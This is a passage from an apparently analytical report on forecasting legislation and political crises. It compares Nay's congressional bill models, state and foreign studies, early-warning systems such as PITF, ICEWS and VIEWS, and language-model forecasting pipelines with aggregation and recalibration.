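He compared all of these with the baseline of past chamber rates. Besides the Brier score he used two other measures. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen law received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Log loss is

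$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[o_i \ln f_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-f_i)\right],$$

where lower is better. Log loss punishes confident mistakes harder than the Brier score does. Giving 1 percent to a bill that becomes law costs 4.6, and giving it 10 percent costs 2.3, while the squared errors are 0.98 and 0.81. A forecast of zero for a bill that becomes law makes the log loss infinite.

Nay ran every model twice, once on bills as introduced and once on the newest version of each bill. The last column is the Brier skill score, worked out from his rounded figures:

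| Model | Data | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Skill over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.157 | 0% |
| Text only | introduced | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.154 | 0% |
| Context only | introduced | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.131 | 11% |
| Text and context | introduced | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.122 | 17% |
| Text only | newest | 0.93 | 0.027 | 0.127 | 23% |
| Context only | newest | 0.87 | 0.028 | 0.118 | 20% |
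| Text and context | newest | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 40% |

With the data available when a bill was introduced, the context model did better than the text model on AUC, the Brier score and log loss. With the newest data, the text model did better on AUC and the Brier score but worse on log loss, which suggests that it made more confident mistakes. The model combining text and context did best on all three measures in both tests.

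Nay also looked at two famous laws, the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law) and the 2009 economic stimulus. With the newest data, the combined model gave them a 60 percent and a 55 percent chance of becoming law, compared with a baseline of 5 percent. These results are weak evidence because the two laws were picked for their importance, and a model that gave every big bill 60 percent would do just as well on them. The 296 other bills whose titles named the Affordable Care Act are a better test. Most were attempts to amend or repeal it, and none became law. The model gave 96 percent of them a chance below the baseline.

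Another problem is that a bill's text can be replaced after the forecast. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act began as a short measure on housing tax changes for members of the armed forces, and the health text replaced it later. The model's 23 percent forecast at introduction therefore did not estimate the chance that health reform would pass.

### Why newer versions predict better

Much of the jump from 17 to 40 percent probably comes from detecting that a newer version of a bill exists, rather than from reading its final wording. Congress generally publishes a new version only when a bill moves forward, and for 87 percent of the bills the newest version was still the one introduced. If all 2,513 laws came from the other 13 percent, about 28 percent of the bills with a newer version became law, compared with none of the rest.

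The effects of context features also depended on whether the model used data from a bill's introduction or the newest data. Longer text lowered a bill's predicted chance of passage at introduction but raised it with the newest data, since bills tend to grow as they collect amendments. A date in the second year of a Congress meant little for a bill as introduced, but in the newest data it could mean that someone was still revising the bill.

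The newest version of a bill can be one from shortly before enactment, so the AUC of 0.96 doesn't show how well the model would predict passage on a particular day in the middle of a Congress. The fair figure for a bill on its first day is 0.85. To measure performance between those points, a researcher would have to freeze each bill at a fixed date and use only the information that existed then.

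Data on a bill's progress also improved predictions of approval in Brazil's federal legislature. In Cabral (2024), the best F1 score was 70 percent using only bills' fixed characteristics and 90.6 percent after adding data on their progress. The F1 score combines the share of approved bills that a model identifies with the share of its predicted approvals that are correct.

### States and other countries

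American states provide far more data than Congress. Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, used over one million bills from all 50 states and Washington, D.C. They predicted whether a bill would receive floor action, meaning that its first chamber approved it or at least held a recorded vote on it. On average, 41 percent of bills got that far. The share was under 15 percent in New Jersey and Massachusetts and 75 percent in Colorado and Arkansas, so they built separate models for each state and chamber.

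Always choosing the more common outcome in each state was right 68 percent of the time on average. Models using only titles and short descriptions reached 73 percent, those using only sponsors 76 percent, and those using all the information available at introduction 86 percent. The paper describes the increase from 68 to 86 percent as an 18 percent improvement, meaning 18 percentage points, and it cut the error by more than half. Adding later events such as amendments and committee votes raised accuracy to 94 percent.

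These figures probably overstate forecasting performance somewhat. Eidelman and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, in which a model trains on nine tenths of the bills, predicts the rest, and repeats this until it has predicted every bill. Unlike in Nay's test, the training data can include bills from the same session as those being predicted, even later ones. The model can therefore learn from how that session's leadership behaved, which a forecaster in January could not do.

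The importance of each predictor also differed by state. Whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party accounted for about 10 percent of the model's explanatory power in Kentucky but ranked near the bottom in Texas, where parties are weaker. Bipartisan sponsorship was among the top five features in Missouri and Virginia but ranked below 200th in Minnesota and Pennsylvania. A model built for one legislature may therefore do badly in another, even within the same country.

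Much less data is available outside the United States. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (Babafemi and Akinfaderin, 2020) used 460 bills from 2009 to 2019, of which 65 became law. The month of introduction, the bill's category and the year were the most important features in the model, and the full text was the least important. Babafemi and Akinfaderin speculated that members of parliament may not read bills thoroughly.

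The sample is too small to support that reading. After setting aside 30 percent of the bills for testing, the researchers had roughly 45 laws to learn successful wording from. Nay had thousands of bills and still found that text alone did not improve the Brier score at introduction. The researchers' best model was right 81 percent of the time, but always answering "no" would be right for 395 of the 460 bills, or 86 percent. The model's Brier score was 0.15, worse than the 0.12 or so that a constant forecast of 14 percent would score. One likely cause is that the researchers added artificial examples of successful bills to the training data to balance the two groups. This helps a model identify rare successes but, like tuning on forecasting-platform questions, pushes its probabilities too high.

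ARIA's *Chance of Approval of Proposed Legislation* describes two Brazilian models, one for each of two presidencies, with test accuracies of 98 and 94 percent. The developers then used the models to forecast 12 proposals that the government had made a priority. Four had been decided, and the models had predicted three of them correctly. Even a model that is right 94 percent of the time would get at least one of four forecasts wrong about 22 percent of the time, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the test accuracies.

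In parliamentary systems, bills are often mainly filtered before they enter the data. In India, according to *DeepParliament* (2022), which presents a dataset of parliamentary bills, a bill goes to Parliament after the cabinet has approved it, so a feature such as "the sponsor belongs to the majority" distinguishes very few bills. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (2025) covers Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its models predict the result for a whole bill with about 82 to 84 percent accuracy. This accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In the US House, according to Yano and colleagues, nearly 90 percent of the bills that a committee recommends survive a recorded vote, so always predicting "yes" can be hard to beat.

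### From votes to a chain of stages

Political scientists have a longer tradition of modelling recorded votes. An ideal-point model places each legislator on a scale, often from left to right, so that

$$P(\text{member } i \text{ votes yes on bill } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the member's position, $b_j$ is the point at which a member would be undecided, and $a_j$ sets the direction and strength of the divide. The model estimates all three from past votes. A new bill has no votes, so researchers have to infer its position from its text or its sponsor. *Party Matters* (2018) does this with both, on votes that were not unanimous. Between 62 and 68 percent of the individual votes in its data from 2005 to 2016 were yes, which is the accuracy of a model that always predicts a yes.

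Forecasting votes well does not solve the main difficulty, because most bills never get one. Staged models deal with this by splitting the question:

$$P(\text{law}) = P(\text{floor vote}) \times P(\text{passes if voted}) \times P(\text{survives the rest}).$$

Suppose a bill has an 8 percent chance of reaching the floor, a 90 percent chance of approval if it does, and, if approved, a 35 percent chance of getting through the other chamber and past the president. Its chance of becoming law is 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.35, or 2.5 percent. If leaders schedule a vote, the first factor becomes 1 and the forecast rises to about 32 percent. Once the chamber approves the bill, it rises to 35 percent.

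In this example, the chance of a floor vote deserves the most attention. Doubling it would double the original forecast of 2.5 percent, while making approval on the floor certain would raise the forecast only to 2.8 percent. Splitting the question also gives the model more to learn from, because many more bills get floor votes than become law.

Each factor must be conditional on the previous stage, which is easy to get wrong. The 90 percent comes from bills that leaders chose to bring to a vote, mostly because they expected to win, so it does not apply to an average bill or to one that members force onto the floor against the leadership's wishes. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three factors is 20 percent too high in relative terms, the forecast is 73 percent too high.

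### Forecasts the public can look up

GovTrack, a website that follows bills in Congress, was an early publisher of forecasts of bill passage. According to The College Fix, its first "prognosis" scores were based on features that had correlated with past success or failure, such as whether the sponsor chaired a committee. GovTrack later took its forecasts from PredictGov, a service that Nay founded with the law professor J.B. Ruhl and others. According to Vanderbilt University's *Curious what Congress will do?*, PredictGov combined a bill's text with hundreds of other variables and updated each score every 24 hours.

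The university's article gives no overall accuracy figure. Its evidence is a single bill, the Republican replacement for the Affordable Care Act, which PredictGov gave a 15 percent chance of becoming law. The bill did not become law, and a forecast of 6 percent, the article's upper limit for the share of bills that do, would have scored better (a squared error of 0.004 against 0.023). A higher forecast may still have been reasonable because the majority's leaders backed the bill, but one failure cannot settle whether it was. The nearest thing to a published test of PredictGov is Nay's study of his research model. Skopos Labs, the company behind PredictGov, also supplied the technology for a "Probability of Enactment" score in the legal database Westlaw Edge, which used more than 250 factors, according to ABA Journal's *New feature in Westlaw Edge predicts legislative outcomes*.

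LexisNexis' *Legislative Outlook Forecast* describes a rival product that rates a bill's chance of clearing its next stage as low (under 40 percent), medium or high (over 60 percent). The company says its forecasts were right more than 80 percent of the time in 2018. It does not say how it counts a medium rating, or how often always predicting the more common outcome would have been right. It does print the past passage rate for the same stage next to each forecast, so users can see how far the model departs from it.

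The tracker 535.fyi uses a staged model trained on the 110th to 118th Congresses, with about 935,000 snapshots of bills at different times and 2.4 million individual votes. According to 535.fyi's *Track record* (2026), its developers tested the model as Nay did, by training it on earlier Congresses and predicting the next. They did this for five Congresses between 2015 and 2024, a period that included two changes of majority. The Brier skill score over the base rate was between 66 and 76 percent for individual members' votes, but only 9 to 13 percent for enactment.

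The site also reports an expected calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, of at most 0.004 for enactment in every test Congress. A constant forecast at the base rate would also do well on this measure, so the skill score is more useful here.

All of these results are backtests. As of its 6 June 2026 forecast run, 535.fyi had no live record, with zero resolved forecasts in each of its eight categories. Dozens of bills have become law since then, so the site should have some outcomes to score. Early live scores will overrepresent successful bills, though, because the site resolves bills that never get a vote only when the Congress ends in January 2027.

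535.fyi's *H.R. 7418 — STEADFAST Act* gives the House bill, which had left committee, a 21 percent chance of a floor vote, a 99 percent chance of approval if it gets one, and a 22 percent chance of clearing the remaining steps, or 5 percent overall. It also projects 304 yes votes out of 430, with a 90 percent interval from 208 to 415. The interval would be no wider than about 288 to 320 if members decided independently, but the site's simulation lets many members move together, as they do when a party leadership changes its position. 535.fyi's *H.R. 5784 — AI–WISE Act* gives that bill, which the House had already approved, a 12 percent chance of becoming law, compared with the 29 percent of bills approved by their own chamber that became law in the 118th Congress.

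The components of a forecast can give very different probabilities. For a bill to fund Congress itself, 535.fyi's *S. 2257 — Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026* puts the chance of floor approval at over 99 percent using the stage model and 44 percent using the simulation of members' votes. The difference barely affects the final forecast, which is under 1 percent because the site forecasts no vote on the bill. The site notes that the low number reflects timing and not whether funding passes. Congress has to fund itself, but it can do so through another bill.

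The Laken Riley Act, an immigration law, was enacted in January 2025, when the president signed the Senate version, S. 5. In June 2026, 535.fyi's *H.R. 29 — Laken Riley Act* (2026) gave the House version a 3 percent chance of becoming law. That forecast is sensible for H.R. 29 but would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the act would become law.

### Language models and trained models on the same bills

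Some recent work uses language models to prepare the input for a trained prediction model. Davoodi and Goldwasser (2024), in *Analysis of State-Level Legislative Process in Enhanced Linguistic and Nationwide Network Contexts*, had GPT-3.5 summarise state bills and list their likely winners and losers. A second OpenAI model turned the text into numbers, and a network linking legislators, bills and interest groups then predicted votes, but not whether bills would be enacted. The study used about 7,000 bills from 2019 to 2022, chosen by a research organisation that follows topical and novel legislation.

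Other researchers have given bills directly to a language model. *Large Language Models* (2024), for example, used GPT-4o to judge 10,000 randomly chosen congressional bills. But no study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared a language model with a trained model of bill passage on the same bills. Le and colleagues come closest, since they cite Nay's work, but for enactment they compare their language models only with the rule based on jurisdiction.

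Comparing a language model pipeline with a statistical model like Nay's would not be hard. The sponsor, committee and cosponsors of every congressional bill are public, and such a model needs little computing power. The pipeline might well forecast better on bills in the news, where it can find recent statements by committee chairs. The statistical model may be better calibrated on the thousands of bills that nobody writes about, because its training data includes far more failed bills. Until someone runs the comparison, we won't know whether a pipeline that beats the base rate also beats a regression on the sponsor's party and committee seat.

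## Political early-warning systems

An early-warning system continuously monitors many countries or issues and ranks or flags those at higher risk. A forecast answers one dated question, such as whether the European Union will adopt an amendment by 1 August. A company could turn forecasts into an early-warning system by running a language model pipeline every week on the 40 AI bills it follows and reading only those whose estimated chance of passing had jumped. Political scientists have run early-warning systems for wars and coups for about two decades and have tested them in ways rarely used in studies of legislation.

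### Missed events and false alarms

Suppose a system covers 100 countries, five of which will have a crisis next year. It raises ten alarms, of which four are correct and six are false. Its recall, the share of crises it catches, is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent.

Most systems give each country a risk score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but adds false alarms:

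| Threshold | Alarms | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| Middle | 10 | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| Loose | 30 | 5 | 17% | 100% |

The best threshold depends on how much damage each kind of error does. The middle threshold does the least total damage if a missed crisis is as bad as five false alarms, and the loose one does the least if a missed crisis is as bad as 30. A law firm that tracks bills for a bank would probably choose a loose threshold, because reading an unimportant bill takes an hour and missing an important one can lose the firm its client.

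The AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, and when events are rare, it can be high even if most alarms are false. Researchers therefore also report average precision, which averages the precision at each threshold, weighted by the increase in recall. A random ranking has an average precision of about the base rate.

### The Political Instability Task Force

The US Central Intelligence Agency funds the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics who model the collapse of governments. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues counted 141 episodes of civil war, sudden loss of democracy or central authority, or mass killing by a state in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a base rate of 1.9 percent.

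The Political Instability Task Force's model uses only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in a partial democracy with bitterly polarised factions as in a full autocracy. Neural networks did not forecast substantially better. According to Parus Analytics, the task force has since collected 2,700 variables, but only a few were important.

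The researchers matched each of 117 onsets with three stable countries from the same region and year because onsets were so rare. In this sample, 87 percent of the cases in the riskiest tenth had an onset two years later. Onsets made up a quarter of the sample, so that figure is not a real-world probability.

The realistic test covered every eligible country from 1995 to 2004. For each year, the researchers re-estimated the model on earlier data, ranked the countries by their conditions two years before, and treated the top fifth as alarms:

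| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

Recall was 86 percent, but precision was only 7 percent, meaning that instability followed 7 percent of alarms, compared with a base rate of 1.7 percent. Even in the riskiest tenth of country-years, only about 11 percent led to an onset. The alarms can help an analyst choose countries to study, but any one flagged country is still unlikely to become unstable.

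Any early-warning system should outperform persistence, the forecast that next month or next year will look like this one. The test excluded countries already in crisis, so persistence meant forecasting no onset anywhere. That forecast would have been right 98 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the model, but it would have missed all 21 onsets. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for persistence.

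The test was not fully out of sample. Goldstone and colleagues re-estimated the weights each year, but they had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets came after that data, and the model put three of them in the top fifth. *The Future is a Moving Target*, a later reassessment, found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in the period the original study tested, so the original result may overstate how well the model predicts in other periods.

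The model is also less useful for predicting when instability will occur than where. Because the conditions it measures change slowly, its accuracy fell only to 75 percent with a four-year lead instead of two. Almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an onset of instability within five years.

### ICEWS

The US defence research agency DARPA started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007, according to Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation* (2013). *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes the models that a Duke University team built for it. The models forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crisis and international crisis three months ahead in 29 countries, mostly in Asia and the Pacific. Software extracted events, such as a government threatening an opposition group, from more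 than 200 news sources. The models combined these events with data on elections, wealth, excluded ethnic groups and trouble in nearby countries.

On held-out data, the five models had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.98 and Brier scores between 0.03 and 0.08. Ward and colleagues do not compare them with a persistence forecast, which repeats the previous month's outcome. This is a serious gap because insurgencies last for years. The team also tested the insurgency model on data that arrived after they had finished it. For the first three months of 2011, it gave the highest risks to India and the Philippines, and both had insurgencies. But both countries' Maoist insurgencies were already under way, so a persistence forecast would have named them too.

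The team also combined the five forecasts into the chance of at least one crisis. If each crisis has a 25 percent chance and they are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent. The combined forecasts were too high, probably in part because crises cluster in the same places. The same mistake is easy to make with bills. If five AI bills each have a 25 percent chance of becoming law but one committee chair can block them all, the chance of an AI law is below 76 percent.

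Lockheed Martin, which coordinated the project, later advertised six-month forecasts for 167 countries with an accuracy above 90 percent. That accuracy means little when crises are rare, because always predicting no crisis would also be highly accurate.

### VIEWS and the no-change forecast

The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), developed by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts state-based armed conflict by month, for countries and for grid squares about 55 kilometres across. It has published its forecasts since July 2018, so anyone can check them afterwards. Hegre (2020) scored the forecasts from the first 18 months and found that they did well compared with earlier tests on 2015 to 2017. The article also includes forecasts for the next three years.

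Much of the system's skill comes from knowing where people have recently been fighting. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reproduces these results for versions of VIEWS with different inputs:

| Inputs | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.632 | 0.049 |
| Baseline and conflict history | 0.892 | 0.225 |
| The same, plus social and natural geography | 0.923 | 0.227 |
| All themes | 0.913 | 0.245 |
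| Full ensemble | 0.948 | 0.277 |

Conflict history alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in average precision. The study's own model, which uses only past conflict, came within 0.007 of the full ensemble on that measure. The table also shows that a high AUC does not guarantee high average precision, since an ensemble with an AUC of 0.948 has an average precision of only 0.277.

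A forecast of no change is hard to beat. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes the first VIEWS competition, in which 15 teams forecast changes in the level of violence. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of those models lost to a forecast of no change on common measures. The models did worst at anticipating outbreaks in places that had been peaceful, the task that matters most for a warning. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* is more positive and calls complex models perhaps the best individual tools available. Both assessments can be true, because a complex model may be the best entrant and still lose to a forecast of no change.

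Part of the difficulty is scoring the forecasts. No one dies in state-based conflict in 87 percent of country-months, so the best single guess is usually zero. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths could mean one or two deaths every month or a 1 percent chance of 120, and only the second warrants a warning.

The next competition therefore asked for probability distributions. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts by 23 June 2024 for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April. The organisers published descriptions of every model and its benchmarks beforehand. Some entries only reuse a country's recent death counts, so they cannot predict an outbreak but are useful baselines. PRIO (2024) also set up a public dashboard to score the forecasts as each month's death counts came in.

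### The Policy Change Index for China

None of these systems forecasts laws. The Policy Change Index, which Chan and Zhong (2018) present in *Reading China*, comes closest to early warning of policy. They built it from the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. They assume that the party uses the paper to prepare the public for a policy before carrying it out, so a change in what the editors emphasise should precede a change in policy.

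For each quarter, a neural network studies the paper's articles from the previous five years and learns which kinds ran on the front page. The researchers then measure how well it sorts two sets of articles it has not seen, one from those five years and one from the new quarter. The index is the gap between the two results:

$$\text{PCI}_s = \left|F_1(T_s) - F_1(s)\right|, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

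where $s$ is the new quarter and $T_s$ the five years before it. If the editors' priorities are stable, the gap is close to zero. A large gap in either direction suggests that they have changed.

The index does not identify the subject of a policy change, so people have to read samples of the articles that the network misclassified. In early 2004, these samples showed that the front page was covering poverty, rural support and social security more than expected. The government later slowed its market reforms and expanded social programmes.

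Chan and Zhong validated the index against a list of 13 major events from histories of China's economy, 12 of which fall after the index begins in 1951. They report clear advance signals for four: the Great Leap Forward, the reforms of 1978, their acceleration in 1993 and the later slow-down. The index also spiked in early 2013, before two initiatives under Xi Jinping. It gave no advance signal of the Cultural Revolution, which Mao planned covertly, or of the 2008 stimulus, a response to a sudden crisis, and it did not register the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. The index therefore anticipated between 4 and 9 of the 12 events.

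Precision is harder to judge because Chan and Zhong, who report no major false alarms, don't define how large a movement must be to count as a spike or how early it may come. The 2004 spike preceded the event on their list by about a year and a half. The 1993 spike came months after the party had publicly endorsed the slogan "Socialist Market Economy", so an attentive reader already knew about the change. With 273 quarters and 12 events, loose matching can make an index look better than it is. The network also used word representations trained by other researchers on the newspaper's text up to 2017, so its backtests for earlier decades contain some later information. Chan and Zhong acknowledge this.

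Early-warning systems have a short record of live forecasts. According to *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* (Zhong, 2024), the index suggested in 2019 that China would make no substantial concessions in trade talks with the United States, and the talks collapsed two weeks later. *The "Value" of Propaganda* (Chan and Zhong) describes a second index, which compared coverage of the 2019 Hong Kong protests with coverage of the Tiananmen protests. On 5 August 2019 the tone matched that of 26 May 1989, nine days before the crackdown. No military crackdown followed in Hong Kong, but Beijing imposed a national security law there in June 2020. Whether the warning was right depends on the definition of a crackdown, which resolution criteria are meant to settle in advance.

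### Language models in conflict forecasting

Language models could help with warning in two ways, by turning news into data for a statistical model or by making the forecast themselves. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) takes the first approach. It uses news text to represent armed groups and governments as lists of numbers, then feeds these to a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. More accurate reading of the news might help, since the event-extraction software in ICEWS was right only a little over 70 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the best human coders.

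*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict* (2025) tests the second route by having GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 forecast conflict trends and deaths in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East between 2020 and 2024. In one setting the models rely on what they learned in training, and in the other they also receive news summaries and conflict indicators from a three-month window. Comparing the two shows how much the recent information helps, but not whether either version would beat VIEWS or a no-change forecast. Both models' training data extend into the test period, so they may have recalled some correct answers instead of forecasting them. Both models are also several generations old.

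Direct comparisons between a current language model pipeline and an established warning system, on the same countries and months, are hard to find. A pipeline would have the best chance of improving forecasts in countries with no recent violence, where conflict history is least informative and news reports might give the first evidence of mobilisation or a broken ceasefire. In countries already at war, a pipeline that only detected the war would do no better than a persistence forecast, which assumes that current conditions will continue.

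### What carries over to legislation

The task force's rolling tests can be applied directly to forecasting bills. Nay's test had the same structure, training on past Congresses and predicting the next. The task force also fixes the lead time, so every forecast uses data from exactly two years earlier. For bills, the lead could be 90 days before the deadline. Bill forecasters could also publish their forecasts and model descriptions before the outcomes exist, as the task force's field does, with almost no extra work.

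For a bill, the no-change baseline predicts that it will be at the same stage next month as it is now. About 270 bills became law in the 24 months of the 118th Congress, so a monthly forecast that no pending bill would become law was wrong for an average of about 11 bills a month, out of thousands. An AI system that cannot beat this baseline on bills that change stage provides no more information than their current status.

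Law-making follows a calendar, unlike war. Legislatures announce markups and votes, sessions end on known dates, and governors have a fixed number of days to sign bills. Persistence forecasts, which assume that nothing will change, therefore fail at predictable moments, such as the last weeks of a Congress or the day before a law expires. A good baseline for bills should include each bill's stage and the time left, which makes it harder to beat than plain persistence. Legislative outcomes are also easier to establish than war deaths, which researchers have to estimate from incomplete reports.

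People also respond to forecasts. Governments and the United Nations want conflict warnings partly so that they can prevent violence, and a warning that succeeds then looks like a false alarm. In the example of 100 countries, if mediators who acted on the four correct alarms had averted two of the crises, measured precision would have been 20 percent instead of 40. Forecasts about legislation could make a bill either more or less likely to pass. A published 60 percent chance of enactment might prompt opponents to lobby against the bill, or persuade a wavering member to join the winning side. A private forecast for one company has little such effect, but a widely quoted one may change the outcome it is later scored against.

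## How a language model pipeline makes a forecast

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline in which language models wrote search queries, filtered and summarised the news articles returned, and reasoned from the summaries to several forecasts. The system combined these with a trimmed mean, an average that discounts outliers. On 914 questions, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowds on the platforms that posed the questions and 0.208 for the best model without search.

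### From the question to a probability

The Model Audit Act, a bill invented for this example, would require companies that sell hiring software to pay for a yearly audit. On 15 March, in the second year of a Congress, a pipeline has to forecast whether the bill will become law before 1 August. A House committee sent the bill to the floor in February, and nothing has happened since.

The pipeline starts by giving a language model the resolution criteria. Suppose that under these criteria the act counts as law if the president signs it or if its audit requirement becomes law inside another bill. The model should note both routes, since it will have to search for each. It should also check whether the criteria are narrower than the headline question, as RAND's were for AI legislation.

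The model then plans its searches. Halawi and colleagues had the model search for the question itself and break it into sub-questions, each with its own query. For the Model Audit Act, the sub-questions might cover the House floor schedule, a matching Senate bill, and any legislation due before August that could include the audit requirement.

In that early system, the developers fixed the search procedure in advance. Newer pipelines use agentic search, in which the model reads the results of one search before choosing the next. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *AIA Forecaster*, using 498 questions from ForecastBench. With the better of two search providers, the Brier score was 0.123 without search, 0.117 with fixed searches and 0.114 with agentic search. Changing the provider mattered slightly more than letting the model choose its searches. Search mattered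 far more on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when the pipeline answered them. The pipeline scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50 percent.

Each document needs a reliable date so that nothing published after 15 March enters the forecast. This is easy in live use but hard in a backtest, because date filters on search often let later information through.

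Search returns more text than a model can use well, so a cheaper model usually condenses it. In the sample prompts in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), each article becomes a short summary with its outlet, date and a relevance score. The instructions tell the forecasting model to accept established facts and to weigh predictions and expert opinions as evidence. A good summary for the Model Audit Act would therefore separate a fact such as "the committee approved the bill on 12 February" from a prediction such as "the sponsor expects a vote this spring".

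Finally, the model outputs a probability, ideally by adjusting a base rate. In the 118th Congress, at most 20 percent of the bills that left committee became law, and about a quarter of that Congress's laws came before July of its second year. Multiplying the two gives a rough starting point of 5 percent. The model might raise this a little for a Senate version with sponsors from both parties, lower it because no vote is scheduled, and end at 4 percent.

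### Combining several runs

If the pipeline starts over, it will run different searches and probably reach a different number. Suppose four more runs give 6, 3, 10 and 5 percent. The run that gave 10 percent found a newsletter reporting that House leaders might attach the audit requirement to an extension of another law, due in June. The other runs had not searched for that information.

The simplest way to combine the five is to average them, which gives 5.6 percent. Another is to average their log-odds and convert the result back:

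$$\hat{p} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $p_k$ is the forecast of run $k$ and $K$ is the number of runs. The five log-odds are −3.18, −2.75, −3.48, −2.20 and −2.94. Their mean is −2.91, which converts to 5.2 percent. The result is lower because log-odds measure distance in ratios, so the single high forecast pulls less on the average.

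The choice of averaging method matters more when a run fails. Some pipelines record a crashed run as 50 percent. If that happened to the run that gave 10 percent, the plain average would rise to 13.6 percent, but the log-odds average would rise to only 7.8 percent. Leaving the failed run out would be better than including it as 50 percent in either average.

When a pipeline takes an unweighted average of the forecasts from several runs, the squared error of that average is never higher than the average squared error of the runs, though the best single run can still be more accurate. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114, with most of the gain coming from the first five runs. Taking the median worked equally well. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) later reported that averaging ten runs of a GPT-5.1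 pipeline improved the score by 6.6 percent.

Runs of the same model can all miss the same information. If no run searched for the June extension, a hundred more might not either. Combining forecasts from different models may help. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tests 1,121 pairs of models. The plain average of a pair's forecasts beat both members in 42 percent of cases, and the log-odds average did no better. An average with weights learned from past questions beat both members in 63 percent of cases. A forecaster of legislation would need many resolved questions to learn such weights.

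Disagreement between runs can also prompt another search. Alur and colleagues gave the runs' reasoning to a supervisor model, which searched to settle points of dispute and then issued its own forecast. The system used that forecast only when the supervisor was highly confident, and otherwise kept the average of the runs. This scored 0.1125 (lower is better), compared with 0.1140 for the plain average and 0.1168 for a supervisor that could not search. For the Model Audit Act, the supervisor would check whether the report about the June extension was true.

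### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the combined forecast to correct errors that the pipeline makes consistently. The usual method, Platt scaling, is a logistic function of the log-odds:

$$p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} + b\right).$$

The developer chooses the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ that give the lowest log loss on resolved questions. A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50 percent, and a slope below 1 moves them towards it. The intercept raises or lowers all the forecasts, which corrects probabilities that are too high or too low on average.

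Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged, for instance giving 60 percent to an event with a true chance of about 85 percent. They set the slope at √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier research, with no intercept. The table compares that correction with one that uses only an intercept:

| Combined forecast | Slope 1.73, intercept 0 | Slope 1, intercept −2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
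| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 67% | 9% |
| 85% | 95% | 28% |

The intercept of −2.7 is the correction from a platform's 28 percent rate of yes answers to the 2.5 percent rate for bills.

The fixed slope lowered the Brier score of Alur and colleagues' pipeline from 0.114 to 0.108. But in Yuan and colleagues' test of GPT-5.1, Platt scaling made the score 1.7 percent worse, probably because some models hedge their forecasts more than others. Developers should therefore refit the correction whenever they change the model.

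Mistakes at this step can seriously mislead anyone following bills. For 40 bills like the Model Audit Act, the raw forecast of 5.6 percent implies about two new laws, while the steeper slope implies 0.3. As with an outdated base rate, the error would have little effect on the Brier score, which would rise by only about 0.002 if the raw forecast was right. Fitting the slope and intercept on bills is also difficult, because only two or three of 100 randomly chosen bills would become law.

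### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a pipeline called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster and measures what its main parts contribute. Many forecasting agents add each search result to a growing text that the model rereads at every step, and models tend to use very long texts poorly. Murphy's pipeline also keeps a belief state, a short structured record that the model updates at each step. It contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. For the Model Audit Act, an entry might give a 4 percent probability with medium confidence, list the committee's approval as evidence for passage and the empty floor schedule as evidence against, and include the open question of whether the act's text could be added to another bill.

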